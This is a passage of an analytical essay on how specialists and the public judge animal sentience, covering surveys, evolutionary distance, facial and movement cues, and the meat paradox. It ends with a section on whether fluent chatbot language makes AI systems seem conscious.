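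The mismatch is still suggestive. It is 49 points for closeness to humans and 42 for facial expressions, compared with between 10 and 29 for the other traits. The questionnaire specified facial expressions "that are observable to humans", and whether an expression is observable depends partly on the observer. Respondents could argue that an expression nobody can see provides no evidence, but that does not justify giving an animal a lower rating because its face is hard to read. Domestication is even harder to defend as evidence, since being untamed does not make a wolf less likely to have emotions. It influenced a quarter of respondents, perhaps because people have watched dogs and horses far more closely than most wild animals.

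The two questions could not test for bias, because they could not distinguish a respondent who uses an animal's evolutionary closeness to humans as a proxy for unknown biology from one who gives closeness extra weight even when the biology is already known.

Respondents did not see themselves as prone to underrating animals' likeness to humans and, if anything, were on guard against it. Of those surveyed, 89% agreed that failing to consider animals' emotions risks anthropodenial, but only 49% agreed that discussing them risks anthropomorphism. In Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals*, Marcela Benítez, one of the researchers, called the difference surprising because the charge of anthropomorphism had long been a leading argument against people who attributed feelings to animals. But the wording may have made the anthropodenial statement easier to agree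 with. It described the danger as ignoring "homologous mechanisms", which humans and other animals inherited from a common ancestor. Someone could readily accept this risk for a monkey but not for an octopus or a bee, if emotions in those animals, where they exist, evolved separately.

### How doubt becomes a low answer

Respondents were less confident about the animals to which they ascribed emotions less widely. Across the eight taxa, a straight-line relationship with average confidence accounted for 92% of the variation in how widely respondents ascribed emotions (R² = 0.92).

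This is odd, because people can be confident that something is absent, just as most people are certain that stones have no emotions. If researchers gave insects low ratings because they had good evidence against insect emotions, many should have been sure of their answers. But very few respondents were highly confident that any taxon lacked emotions or consciousness. Nor did most think the question was beyond science, since only 11% said that nobody could reasonably expect ever to measure animal emotions. One respondent, who denied consciousness to every non-human taxon, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." Zipple and colleagues conclude that scientists who are unsure whether a taxon has emotions tend to assume that it doesn't.

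An invented case shows how much this habit can distort the results. Suppose that 100 researchers all have a credence of 90% that mice have emotions and 45% that fish do. If they must answer yes or no for each animal and choose the answer they think more probable, all of them will say yes for mice and no for fish. The survey will then show a gap of 100 percentage points between the two animals, although the researchers' credences differ by only 45. A reader who sees that no researcher said that fish have emotions would not guess that they all thought it almost as likely as not.

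Real respondents could choose from four answers and did not all agree, so the effect would have been milder. It could still make evolutionary distance look more influential than it is, because confidence also falls with distance, so people who treat doubt as a no will do so most often for the animals furthest from humans. Scientists can express doubt without saying no, as the signatories of the 2024 declaration on animal consciousness did by referring to a realistic possibility.

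The R² of 0.92 comes from only eight points, one for each taxon, and each point is an average over many people. Averaging hides disagreements between respondents, so the figure does not show that an individual who is less sure about fish also gives fish a lower answer. *Data from* (Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2026) includes each anonymous respondent's answers and confidence ratings, so anyone can test this directly.

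Looking only at confident respondents comes closer to an individual-level comparison. The share ascribing emotions to most or all fish is 81% in this group, compared with 53% in the full sample, and for insects it is 45% compared with 25%. The gap between fish and mammals other than primates shrinks from 36 points to 15, and the gap between birds and those mammals almost disappears. The share for cephalopods matches that for birds. Insects remain 51 points behind those mammals, compared with 64 points in the full sample. Uncertainty could therefore account for much of the apparent decline among vertebrates, but only a modest part of the gap between mammals and insects.

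That interpretation assumes that confident respondents differ from the rest mainly in not having to fall back on a default answer. But some probably know more about the animals, so their higher answers may reflect better evidence. Others may have become confident because they already believed that fish have emotions. For insects, where average confidence was only 2.5, the confident group may also have been small.

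Respondents who felt most comfortable discussing their beliefs about animal minds at a professional meeting were also more confident in their answers. Zipple and colleagues point out that if confident researchers speak and publish more, the public will hear opinions more favourable to animal emotions than those of the field as a whole. An organiser who chose experts for an elicitation by their prominence could introduce the same bias.

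Some evidence suggests that non-specialists underrate animals even when researchers give them the evidence. The University of Kent's *Why people struggle to believe that animals are capable of feelings* reports that participants in a set of psychological studies gave animals less credit than the evidence warranted. The researchers could compare participants' beliefs with the available evidence, a standard that Zipple and colleagues did not have. Whether specialists would do better on such a test is unknown.

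Self-selection may also have biased Zipple and colleagues' survey. People who find animal emotions interesting, or already believe in them, may have been more willing to answer. If believers were overrepresented, the percentages are too high for the profession as a whole. The researchers found no sign that answers differed between students and faculty, or between neuroscientists and others, but these comparisons leave out the people who ignored the email.

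They also argue that self-selection matters less for comparisons within one person's answers, since a believer would tend to rate all animals highly. That is reasonable, but self-selection could still distort the comparison between animals. Nearly everyone ascribed emotions to primates, so extra believers could hardly raise that figure, but they could raise the figures for fish and insects a good deal. The decline with distance might therefore be steeper in the profession than in the survey.

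### Animals at the same distance

If judges responded to evolutionary distance itself, they would give similar ratings to animals equally distant from humans. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2025) allows a check of this because it collected ratings of single species instead of broad taxa. The researchers invited 156 conservation centres and veterinarians and analysed answers from 87 people of 30 nationalities, mainly biologists, veterinarians and animal keepers. Respondents rated 15 species from 1, "has no consciousness", to 7, "has consciousness comparable to humans". The researchers define consciousness as the ability to be aware of subjective, affective and perceptual experiences, which is close to the broad sense of sentience.

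Octopuses and insects belong to a branch that split from the human line before molluscs and insects split from each other, so every animal on that branch is equally distant from humans. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, therefore give the whole branch a single divergence time. The table arranges Yakhlef and colleagues' ratings by evolutionary distance from humans, starting with the closest relatives. Animals in the same row are equally or almost equally distant.

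| Branch | Mean rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Great apes | chimpanzee 6.6 |
| Rodents | rat 4.9 |
| Other mammals in the survey | elephant 6.2, dolphin 6.2, wolf 5.5, leopard 5.2 |
| Birds and reptiles | raven 5.7, house sparrow 4.1, ball python 3.3 |
| Amphibians | tree frog 3.1 |
| Bony fish | salmon 3.2 |
| Molluscs and insects | octopus 5.5, honeybee 3.3, cockroach 2.3, housefly 2.2 |

Evolutionary distance from humans roughly predicts the ratings. The average is 5.8 for the six mammals, 4.4 for the birds and the python, and just over 3 for the frog and the salmon. But ratings differ widely between animals in the same row. The octopus is 3.3 points above the housefly, which is three-quarters of the difference between the housefly and the chimpanzee. The raven is 2.4 points above the python. The honeybee scores slightly higher than the salmon and the frog, though both are much more closely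 related to humans.

The rat's rating is particularly hard to explain by evolutionary distance. Rodents and primates share a more recent ancestor with each other than either does with wolves, elephants or dolphins, so the rat is the chimpanzee's closest relative in the table. Yet it has the lowest rating of the six mammals. The difference in distance is small, so if distance alone determined the ratings, the rat would be rated about the same as elephants and dolphins, or slightly higher. Instead, they are rated 1.3 points above it.

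A lack of research also cannot easily explain the rat's position, since rats are among the best-studied mammals for direct evidence about emotion in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness* notes that rodents have long been the favourite animals of affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent decades arguing that specialised circuits in the midbrain support seven basic emotions in mammals.

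The low rating may not be a mistake, though. The top point on Yakhlef and colleagues' scale is human consciousness, so respondents were partly rating likeness to humans. A keeper who was certain that rats feel pain could still choose 5 if a rat's inner life seemed simpler than a person's. The ratings show that conservation workers think a rat's consciousness is less like a human's than an elephant's is, but not that anyone thinks rats are less likely to be sentient.

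#### Why some animals rise above their relatives

Animals equally distant from humans can differ in ways that matter to sentience, so unequal ratings may also reflect evidence. Octopuses and houseflies have very different nervous systems and behaviour, and ignoring these differences would be a mistake. The conservation workers viewed octopuses favourably, as did Zipple and colleagues' respondents, only 2% of whom had studied any cephalopod. Zipple and colleagues doubt that personal experience explains their respondents' view. They suggest that researchers may have picked it up from scientific and popular works, such as the book *Other Minds* and the film *My Octopus Teacher*, or that it may reflect the greater legal protection cephalopods now receive in research, especially in Europe.

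Yakhlef and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the raven. Ravens and house sparrows belong to the same order of birds, but scientists and the media have given ravens a reputation for intelligence. Such a reputation can reflect real findings, and a specialist who has never worked with ravens may reasonably rely on it. But relying on reputation can also mean overlooking animals that have received little media coverage.

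Bees and cockroaches make a closer comparison, since both are insects, but bees' minds have been studied more. Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) reports that scientists in London gave bumblebees small wooden balls and saw what they could only describe as play. Someone who knew of such work on bees but not on cockroaches could fairly rate bees higher, as long as they did not treat the lack of cockroach studies as evidence against cockroach sentience. Yakhlef and colleagues also mention less defensible reasons. People value bees as useful and treat cockroaches as pests, and they may find bees more attractive. Some populations of bees and wolves are also threatened and legally protected, which may lead conservation workers in particular to value them more. The ratings cannot separate these explanations, because bees and cockroaches differ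 in all of these ways.

Ravens and octopuses don't look much like people, but they have a reputation for being clever that their relatives, equally distant from humans, lack. If likeness to humans explains their ratings, it must be likeness in ability. This fits with Zipple and colleagues' finding that advanced cognitive abilities influenced 87% of respondents, more than any other trait. It also raises a different concern about bias. An animal can suffer without being good at solving problems, so someone who treats intelligence as a measure of sentience may rate octopuses fairly but underrate frogs.

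Each respondent also answered 28 questions about the mental abilities of the one species they worked with most, and Yakhlef and colleagues added up the answers to form an index. People who worked with mammals gave the highest totals, followed by those who worked with birds and then reptiles. In their statistical model, the reptile totals were about a third lower than the mammal totals. Within reptiles, crocodiles and their relatives scored above turtles and tortoises, and snakes scored lowest, although all of these are equally distant from humans. Yakhlef and colleagues suggest that snakes may seem more distant than they are because they have no limbs and behave unlike people. The only respondent who worked with octopuses gave the highest total of all, but one person's answers prove little.

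For a few animals, the researchers could compare these answers with profiles that Birch and others had drawn up from published evidence. The two mostly agreed for elephants and cephalopods, but respondents rated elephants' perceptual richness higher than the limited evidence on their sight and touch supported, and overestimated cephalopods' self-consciousness. Yakhlef and colleagues attribute such overestimates to anthropomorphism, in which people fill a gap in the evidence with their own experience. In Zipple and colleagues' survey, respondents seemed to answer no when evidence was missing. Experts may do either, perhaps depending on how much the animal already impresses them.

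### Evolutionary distance and empathy in the public

Few people know how long ago humans and salmon shared an ancestor, so evolutionary distance probably influences their judgements through traits they can see. Miralles and colleagues tested this by showing members of the public pairs of photographs of unnamed organisms. The photographs came from a set of 52 species, including humans, other animals, four plants and a fungus. Some participants chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, which the researchers called empathy. Others chose the organism whose life they would save first, which the researchers called compassion. The analysis covered 2,347 adults of European nationality.

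A species' score was the proportion of times that people chose it when it appeared. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. They fell steeply with evolutionary distance from humans, up to species whose ancestors separated from those of humans about 611 million years ago (give or take roughly 90 million years), near the point at which lampreys separated from the line leading to humans. Among more distant species, which include insects, octopuses, jellyfish and plants, the scores levelled off. Compassion scores followed a similar but shallower curve.

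Miralles and colleagues think that people respond to visible features they recognise from humans, such as a head with sense organs at the front of the body. They note that resemblance can differ from relatedness, as with the coelacanth, a fish that is more closely related to humans than to trout but looks much more like a trout. Similarly, sea squirts and starfish are more closely related to humans than insects are, but they have no obvious head, and people empathised with them about as little as with organisms from much more distant branches. Evolutionary distance predicted empathy well across the 52 species because close relatives usually look more like people, but it predicted less well where they did not.

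This study provides little evidence of what participants believed. A person may feel unable to understand a trout's emotions and still be sure it has them. People may also choose to save an organism for reasons unrelated to its feelings. The oak received much more compassion than empathy, and the tick much less. Miralles and colleagues measured a spontaneous response that could sway a judgement of sentience if the judge did not correct for it.

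Specialists might correct for this bias, or their training might make them more cautious. Zipple and colleagues note that their respondents' answers decline with evolutionary distance from humans much as public attitudes do, but the studies of the public used different questions. In *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025) designed a direct comparison of a nationally representative sample of 444 Americans with 100 animal researchers, to find out which group is more sceptical about animal consciousness and emotions. Their abstract describes the comparison as planned and gives no result. If researchers are more sceptical than the public about fish, this could mean that they know the evidence better or that they are quicker to answer no when unsure.

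## Faces, appeal and familiarity

Miralles and colleagues think people judge animals by the traits they can see. This would put a trout at a disadvantage, because its face hardly moves, it lives under water and it makes no cry when it is hurt. In Zipple and colleagues' survey, 51% of the researchers said that facial expressions had influenced their answers. Experimenters can test such a cue by changing only an animal's face or speed. But many experimenters measure how much people like an animal or want to look after it, and people can like an animal more without being any surer that it feels pain.

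### How the cues could work

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz used the term "baby schema" for a set of infant-like features: a large head, a round face, a high forehead, large eyes, and a small nose and mouth. He thought these features trigger an innate urge to give care. *Pet Face* (Borgi and Cirulli, 2016) reviews evidence that people respond in the same way to dogs and cats, which keep some juvenile features into adulthood. An observer who feels protective towards an animal might find it easier to believe that it suffers, but that would need separate evidence.

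Facial movement could have a more direct influence, because people read it as emotion. *The mind behind anthropomorphic thinking* (Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal, 2015) describes a brain region that responds to facial expressions and to moving bodies, hands and mouths. Animals and even robots can activate it. The brain's movement areas also respond when people watch an action they could perform themselves. In one brain-imaging experiment, these areas responded to the sight of a dog biting but not barking. People cannot copy a fish pumping water over its gills, so they may lack this way of imagining its experience, although the experiment did not include fish.

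Familiarity may matter because people who live with an animal get practice in interpreting it. A dog owner, for example, has seen years of greetings, sulks and frights. Vivid portrayals can replace some of that contact, as popular films about octopuses may have done. But contact does not necessarily make people overrate animals. *Our Beastly Selves*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research comparing judgements of dogs with judgements of people, which found that animal caretakers projected their own traits onto animals no more than onto other humans.

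### A theory of when people anthropomorphise

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, combined several of these ideas in a theory with three factors, one of which is cognitive. People know far more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they start from that knowledge when they interpret something else, especially if it resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, lists a human-like shape, a voice and gestures among the cues that bring this knowledge to mind. According to Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to do this.

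The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the need to understand and predict other agents, which should be strongest when an animal is unpredictable and its behaviour matters to the observer. Sociality motivation is the need for company. *Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people who felt lonely saw their pets as more sentient. Faunalytics' *Companion Animals, Anthropomorphism, And Sociality* points out that the early studies linking loneliness to such views of pets used only college students.

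The theory predicts that some factors increase what people attribute to familiar animals and others reduce it. A dog behaves enough like a person to bring knowledge about humans to mind, and it is good company, and both should increase what its owner attributes to it. But the owner also learns what a particular bark or posture means in dogs, and can use that knowledge instead of guessing from the human case. The dog also becomes more predictable, which weakens the effectance motive. An unfamiliar fish has few human-like features and offers no company, so it should prompt anthropomorphism mainly in the few people who need to predict what it will do.

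Epley and colleagues' theory is about when people use human traits to interpret other beings, not whether they are right to do so. Loneliness may be part of why an owner believes that a dog feels pain, but the belief may still be true.

### Experiments on cuteness and expression

In an experiment with children aged three to six, Borgi and Cirulli edited photographs of human, dog and cat faces to make each one more or less infant-like, then recorded where the children looked. The children looked longer at the more infant-like version of adult faces, but there was no difference in looking time between the versions for babies, puppies or kittens. The editing also changed how cute the children found the faces.

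Responses to cuteness can carry over from one species to another. In *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, 24 students in Bern looked at cute or less cute puppies before rating the faces of human infants, and the puppies affected how cute the babies seemed. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, a critical review, describes a study by Kruger in which people were more motivated to interact with young birds and reptiles of species that need parental care than with those of species that can look after themselves from birth. Borgi and Cirulli list large body size among the traits that most consistently make people prefer an animal.

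These studies measured gaze, cuteness, preference or willingness to interact, not beliefs about sentience. *Who Sees Human?* reports that people more inclined to anthropomorphise also show more moral care and concern for non-human agents, but such concern doesn't necessarily reflect a belief about sentience, since a person may want to protect an animal because it is rare or beautiful.

*Solidarity with Animals* reports an experiment on facial expression in which 86 students in Montreal wrote about a series of photographs. One group saw seven animals with human-like expressions such as joy or contempt. Another saw the same species in settings that emphasised their difference from humans, such as a cow eating grass, and a third saw buildings and street furniture. The setting changed along with the face, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of expression. The researchers were also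 interested in solidarity with animals, which someone could feel more strongly without changing their mind about whether cows are sentient.

Other researchers study how people tell one emotion from another. In *Comparing emotion inferences from dogs (Canis familiaris), panins (Pan troglodytes/Pan paniscus)*, participants looked at 96 photographs of people, dogs, and chimpanzees or bonobos in happy, sad, frightening or neutral situations. The photographs were cropped to show only the face. A task like this can show whether people recognise fear in a dog, but only if we assume that the dog has emotions.

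### Experiments on speed of movement

The experiments on movement are more relevant because participants rated minds. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) tested the hypothesis that people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed than to things that move faster or slower. All four studies supported it.

| Participants | What they judged | What varied | Result |
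|---|---|---|---|
| 240 students and pedestrians | 22 familiar things, including animals, plants and a rock | Nothing; participants rated speed themselves | The further from human speed, the lower the rating of mind (average correlations from −0.44 to −0.63) |
| 63 students | Films of robots, toy figures and moving shapes | Speed of the film | Speed explained 15% of the variation |
| 49 students | Films of people walking down a street | Walking speed | Speed explained 26% of the variation |
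| 94 students | An animated purple blob eating a car | Speed of the people in the background | Relative speed explained 4% of the variation |

The figures of 15% and 26% leave out stable differences between participants, because everyone in those two experiments saw all three speeds. When the researchers used only the first walker each person saw, the 26% figure fell to 18%. The blob moved at the same speed in every version of its film, so its result is the best evidence that people compare a thing's speed with human speed. That effect was also the smallest, and it only just reached statistical significance.

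Only the first study included real animals, and nobody manipulated their speed. The rock and the plants, which barely move and which hardly anyone thinks have minds, probably inflate its correlations. Among the 17 non-human animals alone, a curve relating speed to mind explained 37% of the variation in average ratings. The ratings also covered much more than sentience. For the robots and the blob, the researchers averaged answers about consciousness, intention, thought and intelligence. For the walkers, they asked about competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind. They did not ask whether anything could feel pain or pleasure.

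In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) showed participants films of people walking at slow, average and fast speeds. People walking at average speed attracted more positive judgements and fewer negative ones. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the earlier results may reflect a general liking for people who move at a normal pace. If so, ratings of mind can partly measure appeal, and the same could be true in other studies that ask people how much mind an animal has.

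All these experiments tested laypeople, most of them students. Zipple and colleagues asked specialists about faces, but only what they thought had influenced them. The experiments show that small changes in appearance or movement can alter how people respond to an animal or a moving shape, but they cannot show that the same changes would alter an expert's credence in sentience.

### What the public thinks about fish

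Fish lack several of these cues. Rucinque, Souza and Molento (2017), in *Perception of Fish Sentience, Welfare and Humane Slaughter by Highly Educated Citizens*, analysed online answers from 395 people in Bogotá, Colombia, and 387 in Curitiba, Brazil. About 95% had at least started higher education, because the researchers recruited largely through universities. When asked whether fish can suffer and feel emotions such as fear and joy, 80% in Bogotá and 72% in Curitiba said yes, 8% and 11% said no, and the rest were undecided.

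Even more respondents, about 93% across the two cities, agreed with the more concrete claim that taking a fish out of water makes it suffer. At least 17% must therefore have agreed with this claim but not with the broader question, even though that question also mentioned suffering. The word "joy" may have put some of them off. One woman in Curitiba believed that fish feel fear, suffering and pain but was not sure about joy.

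Respondents also rated 11 animals on a scale from 1 (the animal does not feel emotions) to 5 (it certainly does). The scale mixes certainty with degree, because the researchers described the values in between as a growing capacity to feel. Ratings tended to fall with evolutionary distance from humans, and human babies scored significantly higher than fish. Respondents could also answer "I do not know", and in Bogotá 0.8% did so for dogs, 4.5% for fish and 13.7% for cockroaches. Most people were therefore willing to rate a fish, and few had to give a low score just because they were unsure.

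Rucinque and colleagues suggest that people find emotion hard to recognise in fish because fish differ from humans in body, facial expression and surroundings. Their survey did not test this. The sceptical respondents they quote gave other reasons, saying that animals act by instinct, that fish have no awareness or that fish are less developed than mammals. The stillness of fish faces could have influenced these respondents unconsciously, but their answers are not evidence that it did.

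Comparisons with amphibians are weak evidence that silence and life under water are not the main reasons people give fish low ratings. Many frogs call loudly and spend much of their time on land, so if those were the main reasons, frogs should be rated clearly higher than fish. Faunalytics' *Not All Companion Animals Are Seen As Equal* describes an online survey, in English and Italian, in which 734 people rated animals that are popular as pets. Mammals scored highest, followed by birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and arthropods, but fish and amphibians did not differ significantly in perceived capacity to suffer. The conservation workers in Yakhlef and colleagues' survey also gave the salmon and the tree frog almost the same rating for consciousness.

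A frog's face is about as stiff as a fish's, so faces could still explain why both score low. Octopuses make that explanation less convincing, because they live under water, make no cries and have nothing like a mammal's face, yet the conservation workers rated the octopus far above the salmon. An animal can evidently get a high rating without any of the three cues if people think it is clever.

In print, specialists on fish mostly argue about behaviour and fish's lack of a neocortex. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a review of fish pain, counted 43 published responses to one sceptic's argument and found that 83% took no firm position on whether fish can feel pain. An animal's face could still affect how convincing someone finds an argument about the cortex, but a survey of stated reasons would not detect that effect.

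### Whether a grimace is evidence of pain

Researchers have developed grimace scales to assess pain in mice, rats, rabbits, horses and several other mammals. For a mouse, an observer scores how far the eyes have narrowed, whether the nose and cheeks bulge, and how the ears and whiskers have moved. Researchers check such a scale by comparing scores before and after a painful procedure, and with and without a painkiller.

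A scale that passes these checks is useful to a vet who already accepts that mice feel pain and wants to know how much pain a particular mouse is in. It is weaker evidence that mice feel anything. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* lists responses that occur in subjects assumed not to be conscious, including people under anaesthetic and mammals whose cerebrum has been disconnected or removed. Such subjects can react with apparent emotion, and painkillers can change their reactions. A grimace that fades after a dose of morphine might therefore occur without felt pain. A mammal's grimace is still some evidence of felt pain, because humans and other mammals share a common ancestor.

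An invented example shows why the absence of a grimace is evidence against sentience in a mouse but not in a trout. Suppose that 90% of injured mammals would grimace if their species were sentient, and 45% would if it were not. Seeing a grimace then doubles the odds of sentience. Seeing none divides the odds by 5.5, because the probability of a still face is 10% if the species is sentient and 55% if it is not. Trout don't have the facial muscles that mammals use to grimace, so a trout's face would stay still whether or not trout were sentient. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds should not change. A specialist who started at 50% and treated the trout's still face like a mouse's would wrongly drop to about 15%.

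Fish may also signal distress in ways that people cannot notice. Rucinque and colleagues point out that many fish communicate by producing and detecting electric currents in the water.

Applying the same strict standard to fish weakens some of the evidence that they are sentient. If painkillers can change the reactions of unconscious subjects, then morphine's effect on an injured trout is weaker evidence of sentience than it first appears. The review suggests looking instead at some kinds of learned behaviour, tasks that rely on working memory, and methods that train animals to report their own state. A fish could pass such tests without moving its face. The review does not yet accept that there is strong evidence of sentience in fish, but it treats them as sentient as a precaution.

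### Denial of mind to animals that people use

Fish may also get low ratings because people eat them. Many people like animals and dislike hurting them but also eat them, a conflict that psychologists call the meat paradox. Believing that the animals have simpler minds can reduce the discomfort. *The Scientific Study of Consciousness Cannot and Should Not Be Morally Neutral* (Mazor, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Brock Bastian and colleagues in which people attributed fewer mental capacities to lambs and sheep after a reminder that the animals would become food. The reminder changed neither the animals' faces nor their evolutionary distance from humans, so neither can explain the difference.

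But a wish to justify eating meat cannot be the whole explanation. In studies by Leach and colleagues, people gave animals less credit than the evidence warranted, the University of Kent reported. Participants first estimated how likely it was that pigs have a capacity such as empathy. They then received a hint that pigs do or don't have it, knowing that each hint had a two-in-three chance of being right. Someone who starts at 60% and receives a positive hint should move to 75%. Someone who moves only to 65% has given the hint too little weight.

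Across five studies with 2,417 participants, people adjusted their estimates too little after hints that animals have mental capacities and too much after hints that they don't. The effect was weaker when the questions were about humans. Leach and colleagues expected the 400 vegetarians and vegans in one study to overrate pigs' mental capacities, but report underrating as the overall pattern across the five studies. People who don't eat pigs have less need to justify eating them, which suggests that a more general belief in human superiority also plays a part.

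The Bogotá and Curitiba survey gives only mixed support to the idea that use lowers ratings. More respondents in Curitiba than in Bogotá had been fishing at least once (77% against 46%), and fewer said that fish feel emotions. But they gave higher scores for the suffering of fish out of water. In both cities, more than 70% thought that fish caught with a hook and line suffer a lot, although people eat many of those fish. Only 12% thought the same of pet fish. These answers probably reflect what people think happens to the fish in each setting as much as what they think a fish can feel.

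Appeal, use and evolutionary distance usually vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. Dogs are mammals, many people find them lovable, and few people in Bogotá or Curitiba eat them. Fish are more distantly related to humans, harder to read and commonly eaten. Differences in use are smaller in the pet survey because people keep all of its species as companions. Goldfish and koi still scored below the mammals and birds, some of which, such as rabbits and chickens, are also eaten, so use as food cannot easily explain the whole gap.

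Rucinque and colleagues' survey included dogs, wolves, rats, cattle, sheep, chickens and pigeons, which are all fairly closely related to humans but differ greatly in appeal, familiarity and use. The researchers found no significant differences between the ratings of these animals. Ratings varied widely from person to person, which could have hidden a modest effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with a large effect of cuteness or meat-eating on what these respondents believed about mammals and birds. Appeal and use may have more influence on ratings of fish, about which people are less certain, but the survey cannot show this because it had only one rating for all fish.

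### Pressure on scientists

Mazor and colleagues argue that consciousness researchers face a similar pressure to reach conclusions that fit the way people already treat animals. Their example is a scientist who believes that any being able to combine information from different senses is conscious, that consciousness gives a being moral status, and that insects have no moral status. If the scientist learns that bees can combine information from different senses, at least one of these beliefs has to change. Giving up the first belief, a theory of consciousness, would let the scientist go on treating insects the same way, so the scientist would be tempted to give it up whether or not it is wrong.

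This is an argument about incentives, and Mazor and colleagues do not test whether scientists give in to them. They also mention an opposite case, in which European law began to protect octopuses and their relatives in research after evidence accumulated that these animals can suffer.

These incentives can conflict. Experiments that implant electrodes in monkeys' brains to study consciousness are relevant only if the monkeys are conscious, but their being conscious makes the procedure harder to justify. Mazor and colleagues see the same problem in depression research that uses distressed animals as models of human patients. Scientists in both fields have a professional reason to believe that the animals have experiences and a moral reason to hope that they don't. The professional reason is weaker for scientists who use fish to study growth or toxic chemicals, so any pressure to deny sentience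 may be stronger in their work.

An organiser could look for this bias by comparing the credences of scientists who experiment on fish with those of equally knowledgeable scientists who only observe them. A lower average among the experimenters would fit Mazor and colleagues' argument but not prove it, because people who already doubt that fish can feel may be more willing to experiment on them. Asking the same scientists before and after they begin such work would help distinguish these explanations.

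## Fluent language and the impression of consciousness in AI

Chatbots resemble humans in their use of language, though they have no face and share no ancestor with us. A person's report of sadness is good evidence of sadness, but a model trained on human writing could produce the same words by imitation. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that the imitation is sometimes obvious, as when a model explains how it wrote a text and claims to have read part of it aloud to check the flow. Developers also train models in how to answer questions about their own consciousness, so a model's denial that it is conscious is weak evidence too.

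Experiments are needed to find out whether readers allow for this. Nearly all of those done so far have tested the public, and they mostly collected ratings rather than credences.

### Which kinds of text seem conscious

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) studied which properties of a chatbot's replies make it seem conscious. They generated 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, and picked out 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a distinct point of view. Then 123 South Korean adults read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious each passage seemed, also from 1 to 5. These participants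 knew that an AI system had written the text.

The team fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's ratings. The eight features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants. Among these 82 people, 39 gave higher ratings to passages with more self-reflection, 35 gave higher ratings to passages that expressed the AI system's own emotions, and 39 gave lower ratings to passages that displayed knowledge. Empathy made little difference. An AI system would therefore tend to seem more conscious when it described its own anxiety than when it recognised the user's.

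Some participants rated the more fluent passages higher, and others rated them lower. Fluent language may still be important. The same capable model wrote every passage, so probably none was clumsy, and the researchers' definition of fluency included refinements such as metaphor and humour. Once a system writes well, what it writes about may matter more than further polish.

Kang and colleagues did not rewrite passages to add or remove a feature, so they could not establish that the features caused the differences. Passages about the model's inner life may have differed from the others in ways that nobody scored. The researchers checked that the eight features were not too closely correlated, but a feature could have shared almost 90% of its variation with the other seven and still passed, which would make its separate effect hard to estimate.

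*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes testing cases like this by changing the apparent signs of consciousness in a text while leaving the system itself unchanged. If people's estimates change, the difference comes from how they judge. Kang and colleagues' participants gave different ratings to passages from a single model, but these ratings do not necessarily show that they failed the test. They were rating how conscious each passage seemed, and a person can find one passage more lifelike than another without changing their mind about the model. A stricter version would randomly assign people different passages and ask each person how likely it is that the model is conscious.

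*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants played a game where they could earn more money by "harming" GPT-4. The researchers had set up the model to respond to harm with long, vivid descriptions of suffering and pleas to stop. Participants' average rating of its capacity to suffer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (comparable to humans), rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. Most participants seem to have treated the pleas as pretence, although Caviola cautions that the interactions were brief and artificial.

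### Imagined systems that speak like people

Worries about people mistaking language for a mind go back to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, saw users readily ascribe understanding to it and called this "powerful delusional thinking" (Peters, 2026, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. If this tendency were strong enough to determine people's judgements, we would expect them to rate an AI system that spoke exactly like a person as almost as conscious as one.

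*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with 3,455 participants in total. The researchers preregistered their plans before collecting the data. Participants imagined future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, they attributed about as much consciousness (the capacity for subjective experience) to these systems as to an ant, and far less than to a chimpanzee or a person.

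Caviola describes one scenario from an earlier report of this research. In the year 2200, the participant has an hour-long video call with a new colleague called Emma, who is warm, friendly and just like a human. The participant then learns that Emma is an AI system and that experts unanimously agree that Emma has real feelings. Still, 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant than to Emma. The average sentience attributed to Emma rose only slightly, at most to the ant's level, when the researchers described a year of regular contact, a lifelike robot body or an exact digital copy of a human brain.

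Expert endorsement also raised ratings, by about 5 points out of 100 in the comparison Caviola reports. It is reasonable to defer to specialists on a question one cannot judge alone, so this increase is not a sign of bias. The small size of the increase is more surprising. Participants may have doubted that experts would ever agree, or thought they would be wrong about machines.

Many participants said they doubted Emma's feelings because Emma was not biological. This is an argument about what sentience requires, like the argument that fish cannot feel pain without a neocortex, and it has serious defenders. Caviola cites a survey in which only 33% of philosophers endorsed functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. The low ratings may therefore reflect more than prejudice against machines.

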